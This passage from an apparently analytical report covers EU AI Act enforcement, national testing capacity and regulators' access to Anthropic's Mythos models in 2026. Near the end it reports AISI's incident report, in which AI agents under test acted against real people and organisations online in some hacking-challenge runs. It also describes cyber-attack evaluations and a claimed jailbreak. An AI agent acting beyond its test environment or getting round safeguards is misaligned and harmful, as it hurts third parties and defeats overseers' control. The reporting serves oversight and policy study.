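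If that fails, the authority can turn to the AI Office under Article 75 of the EU AI Act, but it must show that it cannot conclude its investigation without the information and has made "all appropriate efforts" to get it. The Office must then enforce access and pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This process gives the Spanish authority information but no right to test the model itself.

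*Article 88* also lets the authority ask the Commission to use its own powers over the model, including the evaluation procedure described in the previous section, if this is necessary and proportionate to help with the authority's work. The article sets no deadline and does not oblige the Commission to agree.

The Commission may also have little to enforce. The basic duties of model developers cover things like documentation and copyright, and none forbids a biased model. The Commission could check whether the developer had given the French company proper documentation. To make the developer reduce the bias, it would probably have to show a systemic risk, and one hiring tool is unlikely to be enough. Reports from a dozen countries about different tools built on the same model would make a much stronger case.

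### From a Spanish order to an EU-wide ban

The Spanish authority can act against the tool without waiting for the Commission to act on the model. Suppose it opened its investigation on 3 April, asked the AI Office for information on 1 June and received it by 1 July. On 4 September, after hearing the company, it concludes that the tool breaks the Act and orders the company to correct or withdraw it. It can allow at most 15 working days, so the company has until 25 September. The company must correct the tool wherever it sells it in the EU. Because the problem extends beyond Spain, the authority must also send its evaluation results to the Commission and the other member states.

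The company does nothing, and on 2 October the authority provisionally bans the tool in Spain. It notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have until 2 January 2029 to object. If none objects, the ban counts as justified, and the other national authorities must restrict the tool in their own markets without undue delay.

If the French authority objects, the European Commission decides under Article 81 of the Act whether the ban is justified. It must consult the Spanish authority and the company, evaluate the ban and decide within six months of the notification, in this case by 2 April 2029. If the ban is justified, every member state must restrict the tool. If not, Spain must lift the ban. The whole case would then have taken a year, but it could take much longer because the Act does not limit the length of the Spanish investigation. For practices the Act itself prohibits,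 the periods are shorter, with 30 days to object and 60 days for the Commission to decide.

This works almost like mutual recognition, because the other 26 countries may have to act on a Spanish evaluation that their own authorities did not repeat. They need a good account of it to decide whether to object. The notification must contain "all available details", including the alleged breach, the risk and the company's arguments. Test cases and raw results are not specifically required, though the phrase is broad enough to cover them. If the Spanish authority sent only its conclusions, the French authority would have three months to accept them on trust or start its own tests.

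### If the model's developer sells the tool

If the American developer sells the hiring tool itself, only the AI Office can act against the developer, because hiring is not among the exceptions. The Spanish authority cannot start the procedure that led to the ban on the French tool, but it can send the Office a request that names the company, describes the facts and gives "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for suspecting a breach.

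The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. If it does act, it has no deadline for finishing the case.

The AI Office has more ways to investigate than the Spanish authority had. It already supervises the model, so it can ask the developer about both the model and the tool. It can order access to the tool and an explanation of how it works, and its officials can enter the developer's business premises in the EU, though not those in the US. It may ask the Spanish authority to carry out an inspection in Spain or, if that authority agrees, appoint Spanish experts to help. The 200 pairs of CVs could then become part of the Office's own investigation.

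If the Office finds a breach, it can fine the developer and order it to fix the problem. If the developer does not comply, the Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. Other authorities get no three-month period to object, but the Office must notify the national authorities concerned before it restricts the tool in their markets.

The Spanish authority still supervises the supermarket chain, so it would handle a case in which the chain's managers accepted every ranking without looking at the applications. The AI Office deals with the ranking tool. Both may need the same records of how the chain used the tool.

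The AI Office would also supervise the French company's tool if the tool became part of a networking site large enough to count as a very large online platform. It would probably also take over if the American developer bought the French company, because the model and the tool would then come from the same group.

If another company sells a general-purpose assistant that employers can use directly for hiring, and a national authority has sufficient reason to think the assistant breaks the rules, the authority and the AI Office must cooperate to evaluate it. They can also jointly investigate kinds of high-risk system that pose a serious risk in two or more countries.

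### One expert team or 27 authorities

The case for central supervision is strongest when the fault lies in the model. The AI Office can already demand information about the model from its developer. A national authority would have to learn how the model works from scratch, and 26 others might do the same. Central supervision also gives a developer one answer about a product it sells across the EU. Marcelin reports researchers' concern that leaving most of the Act to national authorities could make enforcement uneven.

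Central supervision also appears to need fewer staff. The Commission told member states that supervising these systems centrally would take 53 full-time staff, compared with 117 if national authorities did it. Those 117 would average only about four people per country, too few in most places for a team with several specialisms. However, both figures come from the Commission, which was supporting its own proposal. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission expected to fill 15 of the 53 posts by moving existing staff, which leaves 38 new posts. McNeil gave the same number for the Office's expansion in July 2026, so some or all of those recruits may be meant for supervising products rather than testing models.

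National authorities know more than the AI Office about how people use a product. A Spanish official can better judge whether a ranking of job applicants reflects an ordinary Spanish career or a prejudice, and can more easily talk to the employer, the applicants and the equality body in their own language. In some sectors, national supervisors also have expertise that the AI Office would struggle to build. Financial supervisors, for instance, normally oversee the high-risk AI that banks use in their financial services. The exceptions in the Omnibus reflect this argument, and the main justification given for them is "specific sectoral supervision".

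Independence is another argument for national supervision. Under the Act, national authorities must be independent and impartial. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates with foreign governments. When member states asked whether the Office would be independent enough, the Commission replied that the Office isn't formally a market surveillance authority, so it doesn't have to meet the same independence requirements. The Commission added that it already enforces competition law and other digital laws. This answers the legal question but is unlikely to reassure people worried about political pressure in a case against a large American company.

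On balance, central supervision seems right for faults in the model and national supervision for faults in how people use it. The Omnibus instead assigns supervision according to who made the product. That is easier to apply, because an authority usually knows who sells a hiring tool long before it knows why the tool is biased. The drawback is that the Spanish authority must investigate the French company's tool without direct access to the model, and the AI Office must investigate the American company's tool from a distance.

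### Where evidence can get stuck

The AI Office may send back the Spanish authority's request about the French tool if it decides the authority has not tried hard enough to get the information elsewhere. The Act does not define "all appropriate efforts", so a cautious authority might spend months writing to the French company and the American developer before it asks the Office. The Office also decides what information is relevant. A Spanish tester who wants the developer's own bias tests may receive a summary of them. Without the test questions and settings, the tester will find it hard to compare the developer's results with those from the 200 pairs of CVs.

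The 30-day limit is tight if the Office must first get the material from the developer. The material will often be confidential, and the Spanish authority has to protect it. But if the authority issues an order against the French company, it must tell the company the exact grounds. Its best evidence may be the American developer's secrets, which it cannot simply show to the French company.

Requests about a developer's own product must go through a member state's single point of contact. A spring 2026 version of the European Commission's list of these contact points had no entry for France and marked Spain's as awaiting final adoption. Once the Office takes a case, it must tell the contact point about major developments without disclosing confidential information. The Spanish authority could therefore learn that the Office had opened proceedings without seeing the test results it needs for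 its own case against the supermarket chain.

Reports of serious incidents may also fail to reach the authority in the country where the harm happened. A developer must report an incident involving its own high-risk system to the AI Office, which forwards the relevant information to the authority in the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. If an American developer's representative is in Ireland and the incident happened in Spain, the rule requires the Office to inform the Irish authority but not the Spanish one. The Office can also inform the Spanish authority, and it would be sensible to do so routinely.

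In cases about AI systems, a company's right to see the Office's file does not extend to the Office's correspondence with authorities in the member states, which gives those authorities one protection when they share material with the Office. Much as in cases about models, the Office can still disclose what it needs to prove a breach, and AISI could not count on the exemption.

Even within the Commission, evidence collected under one law cannot always be used to enforce another. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, according to Help Net Security. The AI Act also bans systems that generate such images without adequate safeguards, but only from 2 December 2026, and the AI Office is responsible for enforcing that ban against systems built into X. According to the preamble to the Omnibus,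 information obtained under one of the two laws may serve enforcement of the other "only provided the undertaking agrees". If the AI Office opened its own case about Grok, it would need X's permission to use the evidence the Commission had already collected, or would have to collect it again.

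## Testing capacity in the member states

The Spanish authority in the hiring example needed legal powers and a staff member who knew how to test the tool with pairs of CVs. Many member states are still putting the legal powers in place. Germany has done so but is short of staff. By the Future of Life Institute's count, only nine of the 27 member states had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority as of 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

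### Naming the authorities

Another 12 states had a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named none. Germany's law took effect in July, bringing the total to at least ten. Poland may have followed, since its lower house of parliament adopted a bill on 11 June.

The European Commission's list of single points of contact understates progress because it lags behind national law. In the spring it had only eight names and omitted Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, all of which the Future of Life Institute counts as finished. An official in Madrid with test results to send to Helsinki would have had to find the address somewhere else.

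Denmark's position is unclear. A law in force since August 2025 makes its Agency for Digital Government the coordinating authority. But according to *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, a report in the newspaper B.T. on 6 August 2026, the country had still not appointed a national supervisor and people had no way to file complaints. Both could be true if the 2025 law covers only the parts of the Act that applied at the time.

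The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a much larger figure, which includes the bodies that already enforce EU product rules, among them the Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. These bodies become responsible for AI when the products they inspect contain it. Probably few of them have needed an AI specialist before.

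Much of the delay comes from the need for national legislation. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study from October 2025, found that one week before the deadline many states had not announced their choice or had not put it into law. The German cabinet adopted its bill only in February 2026, and the law took effect on 29 July, four days before most of the AI Act's remaining rules began to apply.

Governments also had to decide which regulators should do the work. Germany considered having its federal data protection commissioner oversee high-risk systems. According to the Weizenbaum-Institut, a research institute in Berlin, the drafters decided against this to avoid splitting responsibilities and because data protection authorities lacked experience of regulating products. Cyprus gave all the work to its communications commissioner, while Finland divided it among existing authorities, including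 those for energy and medicines. A Dutch draft law would involve ten authorities.

The states that missed the deadline helped bring about the postponement of the high-risk rules, and the postponement has reduced the pressure on those states. The Commission can start infringement proceedings against them, but such cases often take years.

While the German bill was still a draft, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch pointed out that nobody in Germany could effectively enforce the bans that already applied, because the delay had left the country without a supervisor even to receive complaints.

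### Germany: a law in force and too few posts

Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) regulates energy, telecoms and post. It is now also the country's main market surveillance authority for AI, single point of contact and central complaints office. Its responsibilities include AI in radio equipment, worker management, critical infrastructure and education (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The financial supervisor BaFin remains responsible for AI in finance, the federal states' media authorities for AI in the media, and existing product inspectors for AI in the products they already oversee.

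A coordination and competence centre at the agency is supposed to help all these bodies with difficult cases. This is a sensible design for testing, because a machinery inspector who may meet an AI problem only twice a year can ask people who deal with such problems every week. The centre needs enough staff for this to work.

The government estimated the need in Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the bill it sent to parliament in March.

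| Federal body | Posts needed | Yearly cost, including overheads |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Network Agency | 43 | €6.2 million |
| BSI, the cybersecurity agency | 13 | €2.5 million |
| ZITiS, which provides technology for the security services | 8 | €1.5 million |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 | €1.0 million |

The network agency would also need €6.3 million a year for expenses such as IT, a link to the EU's database and a regulatory sandbox, which is a supervised environment where companies can try out new AI systems. ZITiS would get a one-off €850,000 for equipment such as powerful workstations and analysis software.

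The 43 posts would outnumber the 36 people whom Stan counted in the AI Office's safety unit, but probably only a minority would ever involve testing a system. About ten are for internal services, and staff in the rest would also have to handle complaints, advise companies, run the sandbox and coordinate dozens of other authorities.

These figures are estimates of need, and the bill left the actual posts to later budget negotiations. On 26 August, Moraht (2026), in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, reported that the government planned no further posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms, although the agency had also taken on other digital laws. She called the gap between its staff and its calculated need huge. BVDW's *Stellungnahme zur nationalen Durchfuehrung der KI Verordnung* (2025), a digital business association's response to an earlier draft, mentions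 a plan for 129 posts at the agency by 2027, though that figure may cover more tasks than the 43.

The bill assigns €33 million of the German administration's total annual cost of about €49 million to the federal states and municipalities, an average of roughly €2 million per state. If each state spends its share separately, none will be able to afford more than a small laboratory. The states may instead hand their supervision of AI systems to the network agency.

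The bill also has an unusual rule that if the agency suspects a federal tax authority of breaking the Act, it may use its powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. If they cannot agree by a deadline, the ministry takes over the case. A foreign authority that receives a German evaluation of a tax authority's AI system would therefore want to know whether it was done by the agency or by the ministry responsible for the tax administration.

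BSI is the most obvious place in Germany to test whether a model can attack computer networks, but it has no power to make developers cooperate. In 2026 it had no access to Anthropic's Mythos, as described in the next section.

### France, Spain and Ireland

The other three countries have chosen different structures.

| Country | Enforcement | Legal position in June 2026 | Technical expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
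| France | Existing authorities, coordinated by the consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate (DGCCRF) | Proposal before parliament | INESIA, a separate network of public research and testing bodies |
| Spain | AESIA, a specialised AI agency, alongside sector authorities | Agency in place since 2023, but the law dividing up the work still a draft | Mainly within AESIA |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies | In force since 2025 | Spread among the 15, with a National AI Office planned as coordinator |

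Ireland was among the quickest to settle the legal side. When it named its 15 authorities in September 2025, the government said the country was one of the few fully ready to enforce the Act, according to *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses' AI Act compliance* (Kroet, 2025). Some of the 15 are experienced regulators with new duties, and Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update* mentions high-risk AI in finance and in certain areas of law enforcement. But the government's claim was about legal readiness, and the list of authorities does not show how many of their staff could test an AI system. The National AI Office, due by August 2026, could matter more for testing than any of the 15 if it employs specialists they can all use.

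Spain went furthest towards a single expert authority, founding AESIA before the AI Act had passed. Under Spain's draft law, AESIA would enforce most of the bans and the transparency rules, and supervise high-risk uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and essential services. It would therefore examine the hiring tool in the earlier example. An agency that tests ten hiring tools will get better at it and can reuse its test sets, but the Irish bodies start with better knowledge of their sectors.

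France separates enforcement from testing most clearly. In early 2025 the government set up INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, without making it a separate legal entity. It connects the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a group of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms. INESIA can study a model and publish its findings, but it cannot fine a company or take a product off the market. DGCCRF would have those powers under the proposal.

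Keeping the two apart may help INESIA recruit, since scientists may prefer a research institute to an inspectorate. But it also makes sharing results harder, because a developer that lends INESIA a model in confidence may not do so again if the findings reach DGCCRF. AISI and the AI Office have the same problem across a border.

None of the four countries can force developers to give its testers access to a general-purpose model, but all of them can download an open model or pay for ordinary access to a commercial one. With enough skilled people, they could learn a good deal that way.

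### Experts and laboratories that states can share

Article 69 gives national authorities the right to call on the scientific panel, and they have been able to do so since the Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026. The German bill explicitly allows the country's authorities to call on the panel.

This could be very useful for a small country. An authority that needs a specialist in medical imaging for three weeks can pay a fee instead of creating a permanent post. However, there are only 60 experts, about two per member state, and they also advise the AI Office. They can help design a test and judge the results, but the authority still has to get access to the product and find somewhere to run the test.

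Article 84 requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" to test AI systems for national authorities, develop new methods and give independent technical advice. The idea comes from the EU's general law on market surveillance, which provides for shared laboratories for ordinary products. Such a structure could run the same test for Spain and Estonia, and other authorities could easily use its results because they would already know its methods. But until the Commission designates one, authorities cannot send products for testing under Article 84.

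Two countries could share the work of a joint investigation, with the AI Office coordinating. For instance, one could test a tool while the other interviews the companies that use it. But this power covers only high-risk systems, so it will be of little use before December 2027. Authorities can still help each other informally in cases about banned practices or transparency.

Sandboxes may build skills in the meantime, because officials who spend months watching a company test its product learn how such products fail. Every member state should have at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027, according to an October 2026 timeline by Marcelin. Officials also write a final report, which the company can show to market surveillance authorities as evidence. A report with test data could save the next authority some work, but it describes a product that the company was still developing with official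 help, and the version on sale a year later may behave differently.

### What the AI Board does about shared capacity

The AI Board's standing sub-group for market surveillance is the only permanent forum where national enforcers discuss AI cases. It also serves as an "administrative cooperation group", the kind of body national inspectors of toys, lifts and other products already use to coordinate their work. In the European Commission's *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups*, the AI Office asked each country for one technical-level representative from its single point of contact, plus a substitute. Only market surveillance authorities and the Commission may attend the meetings, which should make open cases easier to discuss. A second standing sub-group brings together the notifying authorities.

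This arrangement depends on each country having a working contact point. A government that has not chosen one has no obvious person to send. In a country with many authorities, the representative also has to pass information to the right colleagues. Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes how the German contact point collects the responsibilities and contact details of all the country's AI authorities. These details matter because a test result from Dublin about an AI-powered toy, for example, is useful in Germany only if it reaches the right office.

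The agenda for the Board's ninth meeting, on 17 September 2026, included cooperation on market surveillance, recent incidents and the assessment of products before sale, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026). At the tenth, on 18 November, member states described their experience of implementing the Act, including appointing market surveillance authorities, running sandboxes and dealing with banned practices. The Board also discussed new AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chair of the scientific panel, talked to members about how the panel and the Board could work together.

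The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* reports only one decision, that starting with the next meeting, expected in early March 2027, members will elect a chair for two years. The Irish presidency of the EU Council chaired the November meeting, and presidencies change every six months. A chair serving two years could see a shared testing programme through from proposal to first results, but the account mentions neither such a programme nor a testing structure under Article 84.

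The Board will soon have better information about what its members lack. Article 70 requires member states to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff, and on whether these are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the Board, which can make recommendations. The first reports were due in August 2025, when most states had not yet named their authorities. Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, sent governments guidance on what to submit. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring begin to apply. If the reports included the number of people in each country who can test a language model or a medical imaging tool, the Board could see where to share staff.

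### The testing and experimentation facilities

Europe already has publicly funded places to test AI, but it built them for companies. Four networks of testing and experimentation facilities opened in 2023, covering manufacturing, health care, farming and food, and cities. The EU and member states committed more than €220 million to them over five years. A start-up, for example, can try a weeding robot on a working farm or check a diagnostic tool with a hospital before selling it.

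According to the preamble to the AI Act, the facilities should support providers and notified bodies. Market surveillance authorities could also benefit, since the facilities have equipment and realistic test sites that no small authority could afford. Nothing obvious prevents an authority from paying a facility to test a product, and a facility might also be a candidate for designation under Article 84.

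A company that pays for a test wants to find and fix faults, and can stop when it is satisfied. In an enforcement test, however, the authority has to show exactly which version it tested and how, because the company may challenge the result in court. A facility's independence would also be a problem if it had helped develop the product it was now testing for the regulator. It could use separate staff and refuse cases involving recent customers, but in a specialised field those refusals might exclude many cases.

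None of the four facilities specialises in hiring, credit scoring or policing, which are among the most sensitive uses the Act covers, or in the dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models. Their original five years of funding also end around the time the high-risk rules start to apply. For now they mainly serve companies, though authorities could use them in suitable cases.

### Whether every country needs expert evaluators

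Twenty-seven countries cannot each hire a team that can evaluate the most advanced models. If every member state had a unit as large as the AI Office's 36-person safety unit, they would need 972 people, several times the technical staff of AISI. The same specialists can also work for AI developers, which usually pay far more. BVDW objected that building expertise in parallel at several German authorities would worsen the shortage of specialists, and the problem must be greater across the EU.

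The usual reply is that national authorities don't need such people, because most of their work concerns ordinary products. Someone who examines an AI-controlled machine has to know how workers get injured and when a safety stop must engage. The Spanish test of the hiring tool needed realistic CVs, some statistics and knowledge of the labour market. Neither task requires judging whether a model could help build a biological weapon. Article 70 reflects this by requiring staff who understand data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety, and existing standards, as well as AI and data.

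Many ordinary products now contain a general-purpose model, and testing them takes skills that a product inspector may not have. Such a product can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose an assistant for pharmacists gives dangerous advice in 2% of attempts at a certain question. An inspector who asks the question 50 times has a 36% chance of seeing no dangerous answer. After 150 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. Inspectors do not have to be experts on advanced models to know this, but they do need some training in testing software whose answers vary.

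Inspectors also usually test against a technical standard, so they don't have to invent a method. High-risk AI has almost no standards to test against yet. By October 2026, according to Marcelin, the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard under the Act, and it concerns how companies manage quality. Until more standards are published, national authorities will have to devise many of their own tests, and two authorities may well test the same product in ways that don't produce comparable results.

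CMS doubts that most market surveillance authorities could understand a high-risk system's source code if they obtained it. CMS is probably right, but reading source code is seldom the best way to examine a product built on a large model. Testers usually learn more by using the product systematically and recording what it does, and an authority can teach its existing staff to do this.

A country could therefore manage with sector inspectors, a small central team that knows how to test AI, and outside experts for the hardest questions. Germany's plan, as written, resembles this. The largest countries may also want specialists in advanced models, especially for national security. Uuk reported that in the autumn of 2026 Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. Such cooperation would make more sense than having each of the 27 member states try to copy AISI.

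Even the smallest country needs a few people who can read someone else's evaluation critically. If Spain notifies the other member states that it has banned a hiring tool, an Estonian authority does not have to repeat the Spanish test. But someone there must be able to tell whether 200 pairs of CVs were enough, whether the testers used the version sold in Estonia, and whether the result would hold for Estonian applicants.

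## Access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026

In the spring of 2026, officials across the EU had to judge a dangerous new model largely from another country's evaluation. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave access only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* counts 12 American technology companies in the inner circle, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and another 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name.

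According to R&D World, about 50 partners in the programme used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws. Organisations outside the programme had to wait for others to find and repair the flaws in the software they used.

### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview

The UK had access from the start. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published the week after the announcement, describes two kinds of test.

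In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". For the harder challenges, AISI averaged the results over five runs, each using up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

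Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real attacker has to combine many, so AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first scouting the network to fully taking it over, and AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

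Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial part.

The simulated networks were also easier targets than most real ones, because they had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI had given it access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once inside their networks, but could not say whether well-defended ones were at risk. The results may understate the danger in one respect, since the model was still improving when it reached the token limit.

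Part of the report was out of date within a month. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, since no model had finished that simulation before.

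### The EU's position in April and May

Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe what they had seen of Mythos. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. Through those talks, BSI had learned something about how the model worked but had not been able to test it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would not say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but the Commission did not say whether Mythos was part of those talks.

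A spokesperson for the Dutch agency said the impact of the flaws that Mythos had found was "difficult to verify without technical details", according to Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party*. In Britain, AI minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that the government had already acted on AISI's findings.

The Commission kept asking for access to Mythos. On 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told a European Parliament committee that her staff had held some discussions with Anthropic but had not obtained access. Anthropic also declined an invitation to meet MEPs and ENISA, reportedly because it came at short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that once the Office's enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

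George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission in May offering access to a new OpenAI model that, like Mythos, could find and exploit weaknesses in cyber defences. He said OpenAI had also begun contacting member states to help them protect public institutions, utilities and other infrastructure.

The offer was more useful for defence than for supervision. An agency can look for security holes in a power company's network with any sufficiently capable model, so OpenAI's model could partly replace Mythos for that purpose. But supervisors can't learn whether Anthropic's safeguards work by testing OpenAI's model. The offer later gave ENISA access to OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before it received anything from Anthropic.

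Some in Brussels doubted that the missing access was an emergency. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the same committee that companies were successfully repairing their systems with less sophisticated models already on sale. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, said the debate was about a class of upcoming models and that basic security measures would protect against many of them. AISI had recommended similar measures in April, namely prompt security updates, strict access controls and thorough logging.

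### The American order in June

In June, Anthropic released two more models, Mythos 5 for approved partners and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, for the public. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that the US government ordered both offline worldwide three days later because of a claimed jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. CEPS took this as proof that the US could end European access overnight without consulting anyone in Europe.

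Other accounts describe a narrower order. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* refers to temporary export restrictions that in effect banned foreign users. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) likewise reports that the US government made Anthropic suspend access for users abroad. However, according to an ITPro headline from June, Anthropic suspended the models "for all users".

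These accounts are consistent if the order concerned only foreigners and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. An American bank, for example, may employ hundreds of foreign nationals, and Anthropic would not know which employees using the models were foreign. CEPS would then be right about the effect and about Europe's lack of a say, but wrong about what Washington ordered.

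The US lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. According to another ITPro headline, Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access. The government also became more involved in choosing who could use new models. In late June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, at first to a few government-approved partners. Axios called this the first such request to an American company before a release. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

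### September: ENISA gets one model and AISI misses another

In June, Anthropic promised ENISA access to Mythos 5, but it did not provide it until September, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The June promise may be why CEPS counted ENISA among the recipients on 17 June. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that the agency had the model and was testing it. He credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

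BDM links the access to Article 55 of the AI Act, which it says allows regulators to examine models with systemic risk. But Article 55 sets out the duties of model providers, and there is no sign that the Commission used its power under Article 92 to evaluate models. ENISA doesn't supervise general-purpose models, so the AI Office would need its own access or ENISA's results to judge whether Anthropic was complying with the Act.

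The EU was also a version behind. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and ENISA did not have it.

AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before launch either. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that this was the first major model AISI had been unable to test in advance, although comparable American organisations had received it. British officials feared that American developers were turning protectionist. The UK government avoided criticising Anthropic in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI was still working closely with the company and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

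IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave no reason for leaving out the AI Security Institute (AISI). Some people wondered whether the decision was a response to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, though Anthropic did not link the two. The *Incident Report* disclosed that agents AISI was testing had acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge. Mythos 5 was among the models involved. Events later that month suggested that the reason lay in Washington instead.

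### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices behind the June request about GPT-5.6. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

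A senior US official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and the developers were American, so "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If Axios was right that the GPT-5.6 request was the first of its kind, this policy was only about three months old. It also can't have kept AISI from getting every model early, because AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Perhaps US agencies had finished with that model sooner.

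The request may explain the treatment of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad. Anthropic seems to have been waiting for permission, though neither the company nor the White House has confirmed this.

Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) names these as the models affected. AISI could have bought ordinary access to any of them, but it would have tested them with their safeguards on and too late for the developer to fix a problem before customers started using the model. It could not buy access to Mythos 5.1, which was not on general sale.

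On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the reversal may have been part of a wider shift towards taking AI risks more seriously.

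Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The disruption was longer, since the White House must have made its request before Politico learned of it, and by 11 October, 40 days had passed since Mythos 5.1 launched. The reversal allowed the companies to share their models but did not oblige them to.

The table shows what the British and EU bodies had of each model.

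| Model | AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Tested it and published results within a week of the announcement | BSI in talks only; no access for the AI Office; ENISA declined to comment |
| Mythos 5, June | Was testing it by late July | ENISA from September |
| GPT-6 Astra, around the start of September | Tested it before release | ENISA had it by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Not before release | ENISA did not have it on 10 September |
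| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | White House asked developers to wait for US tests | No special access reported |

### Why access was unequal

The simplest explanation for AISI's head start in April is that it had been testing cyber abilities since 2023, and a developer that hands over a model capable of hacking wants useful findings in return. The Decoder argues that the EU had no counterpart at the same technical level, and that Anthropic was not unwilling in principle, since it had signed the Code of Practice. Daniel Privitera, founder of the German AI non-profit KIRA, told Politico that Europe had no plan for securing access to such models.

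Britain was also easier to deal with, because one institute tested models for the whole government. In the EU, the AI Office, ENISA and national agencies such as BSI all had an interest in Mythos, and none could clearly act for the others.

More recipients also mean more places from which someone could steal access or leak a finding. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what attackers could do with it, so it had reason to keep the list of recipients short. However, it has not publicly given this as its reason for making the EU wait. Such problems can also occur at AISI, whose security team discovered the July incident when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems. The team needed about an hour to contain it.

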